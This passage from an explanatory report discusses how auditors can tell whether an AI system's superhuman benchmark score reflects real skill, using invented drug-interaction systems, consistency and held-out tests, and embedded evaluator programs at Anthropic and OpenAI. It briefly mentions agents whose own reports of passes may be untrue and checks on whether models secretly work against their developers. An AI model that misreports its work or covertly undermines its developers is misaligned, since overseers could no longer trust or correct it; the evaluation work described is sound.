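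If the service stored its answers and reused them for identical questions, repetition would make B look as steady as A. Changing an irrelevant word in each repetition should prevent this.

For an agent, the auditor can compare the steps it took in different runs as well as whether its answers were right. Rabanser and colleagues count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, then divide by the length of the longer sequence. If one run searches, reads and answers while another only searches and answers, the distance is 1/3. Similar sequences are modest evidence of a settled method. Different sequences are harder to interpret, because a skilled agent may know several good ways to do a task.

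### Telling A from C

C has passed every repetition test, so the auditor has to change the questions. Whether aspirin is dangerous with warfarin can't depend on which drug is named first. When the auditor swaps the two names in every pair, A's answer changes on 1% of pairs and C's on 15%.

B's votes contradict each other on 18% of pairs, a higher rate, but the order of the names doesn't cause this, because two of B's votes on the same question also disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Neither A nor C changes its answer when the same question is repeated, so all their contradictions come from swapping the names. C seems to have learned partly from how the names appear together, which is a fault that more runs would not remove.

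Finding few contradictions is evidence for coherent specialisation, but a developer could pass this check by sorting the two names alphabetically before the model sees them. The auditor therefore needs checks the developer did not anticipate, such as replacing a brand name with the name of its active ingredient. Contradictions can also mislead if the model failed to recognise the unfamiliar name.

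It is also important to count changed answers rather than changes in the overall score. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rephrasing as

accuracy on rephrased tasks / accuracy on the original tasks,

with a maximum of 1. If rewording turned 5% of a system's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, this ratio would be a perfect 1, although a tenth of the answers had changed.

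The auditor's held-out test uses medicines that regulators approved after the systems' training data ended. The pharmacists drop from 80% to 76% on these, so the new pairs are a little harder. A also drops four points, so it keeps its lead. C drops 16 points more than the pharmacists, to 70%, and now scores below them.

B's single-run score falls from 62.5% to 60%, which lowers its voting score to about 85%. B keeps nearly all of its lead, although that lead comes entirely from voting. The held-out scores show how far each system's skill extends, but not how it arose. If C had scored 86%, its skill would have extended as far as A's, whatever its origin. If A had scored 70%, the auditor would have suspected that it had memorised its 450 right answers.

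A small drop is evidence of structure only if the new cases differ substantially from the old ones. Many new medicines are close relatives of older ones, so a system could do well by giving the answer for the older medicine. The test should include some medicines that work in a new way.

### Looking inside

Many pairs of medicines interact because one blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down the other. With access to A's internal values, the auditor could look for a representation of one such enzyme, alter it, and see which answers change. If the answers change only for medicines that depend on the enzyme, A is applying one rule to related cases. If the auditor finds only separate associations for each pair of names, A is closer to a patchwork.

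Even if an auditor finds a representation of the enzyme in the network, A might not use it. If the auditor doesn't find one, A could still be following some other rule.

Developers' training records would show that C learned from B's votes, which no test of C's answers could prove. But the auditor would still need the tests above to find out what C learned from those votes.

### How many tasks and runs

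With 500 tasks, the standard error of a 90% score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between about 87% and 93%. This is precise enough to confirm a ten-point lead over the pharmacists, but confirming a two-point lead, 90% to 88%, would take about 1,900 independent answers from each side.

Extra runs don't always make up for having too few tasks. Thirty identical answers from A to the same pair contain no more information than one. Each of B's runs is a new draw with the same odds, so 30 runs on each of 500 pairs would reduce the standard error of its single-run accuracy to 0.4 points. Real systems lie between A and B.

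Estimating variance takes about 30 runs per task, the minimum that Hägele and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Doing this for all 500 pairs would take 15,000 runs. An auditor could instead do five runs on every pair and another 25 on a random hundred, for a total of 5,000. The hundred should be random because choosing the pairs that looked unstable would make the system seem more erratic than it is.

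The auditor needs enough pairs in the consistency checks to catch rare failures. If a system contradicted itself on 0.6% of pairs, a random sample of 500 would contain no contradictions about 5% of the time. Finding none in 500 pairs therefore means the true rate is probably below 0.6%, which may still be too high for a hospital.

Each of the four scores is based on 500 independent answers, so the standard error of an excess drop is between three and four points. C's excess drop of 16 points is far too large to be due to chance, but B's excess drop of one point could easily be due to chance.

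### Reading the results together

The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of results. It assumes that copying the prompt scores much worse than the system does. An excess drop is the system's drop on held-out cases minus the experts' drop.

| Single runs | Consistency checks | Excess drop | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the published score | Few contradictions | Small | Coherent specialisation over the range tested (A) |
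| As good as the published score | Many contradictions | Large | Pooled or memorised answers, possibly averaged during training (C) |
| As good as the published score | Few contradictions | Large | A rule that holds only for the original cases |
| As good as the published score | Many contradictions | Small | Broad skill with local faults, or too little computation per answer |
| Much worse | No more contradictions than on exact repeats | Small | Aggregated noise that still cancels on new cases (B) |
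| Much worse | More contradictions than on exact repeats | Large | Aggregated noise combined with stable faults |

Results will often fall between these rows, and a system may belong in different rows for different parts of its domain. Averaging everything into one grade would lose this detail.

Skipping steps is risky because different checks catch different problems. Sediqin and colleagues put recorded passes through four checks, on the grading, the source of the answer, the truth of the agent's own report and stability over five runs. Only 19 of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench cleared all four. On Agents' Last Exam, between a third and a half of the flagged tasks failed only one check. Instability was the main problem on Terminal-Bench but not on Agents' Last Exam, so it would have been hard to know in advance which checks to leave out.

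### Who could do this now

A few outside teams now work inside AI companies with much of the access that a full audit requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

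OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Goodfire, and the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what the assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code, and training and evaluation data.

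None of these teams is tasked with determining whether a superhuman score reflects structure or noise. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, such as whether models secretly work against their developers. But the same access would give auditors most of what outsiders lack. They could use early checkpoints to test a model from before reinforcement learning, and training data to identify a system like C.

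Some of the work already planned is similar to this audit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, though mainly to help the company's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Auditors of a commercial claim would need to be more independent than that. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

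The access is also narrower than the announcements might suggest. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that had "scoped rules of access" for four months. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

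These limits would affect some steps more than others. An auditor can measure single-run accuracy from logs and checkpoints alone, but the reasons for discarding a run may be recorded only in messages between employees.

Readers may not be able to check the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and say how far these depended on redacted material. A company might object less to publishing contradiction rates than to publishing details of its training, but it could regard the number of runs behind each answer as a trade secret. An auditor should settle whether that number can be published before starting the audit, since nobody could interpret a score like B's without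 it.

Evaluators can still do a lot with less access. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's unedited reasoning and access to the final checkpoint through an API, which lets other software send the model questions. That would be enough to measure single-run accuracy, repeat tasks, and run consistency checks and held-out tests. It would not reveal discarded runs, training records or internal values. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve what METR published.

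An outsider with an ordinary paid account can specify the claim, calculate the copying baseline, repeat tasks, apply consistency checks and write held-out cases. If the company publishes the model's weights, outsiders can also freeze the model and examine its internals. Solaiman notes that even reproducing a test may require the weights.

A few hundred published answers would be enough to tell the three invented systems apart. If an outsider asked about 20 pairs five times each, B would change its answer at least once on about eight, and A and C would never change theirs. Swapping the names in another hundred pairs would produce about one contradiction from A and 15 from C. Neither test needs an answer key. The held-out test costs more because someone has to establish the right answers for the new medicines and pay pharmacists to attempt the same questions.
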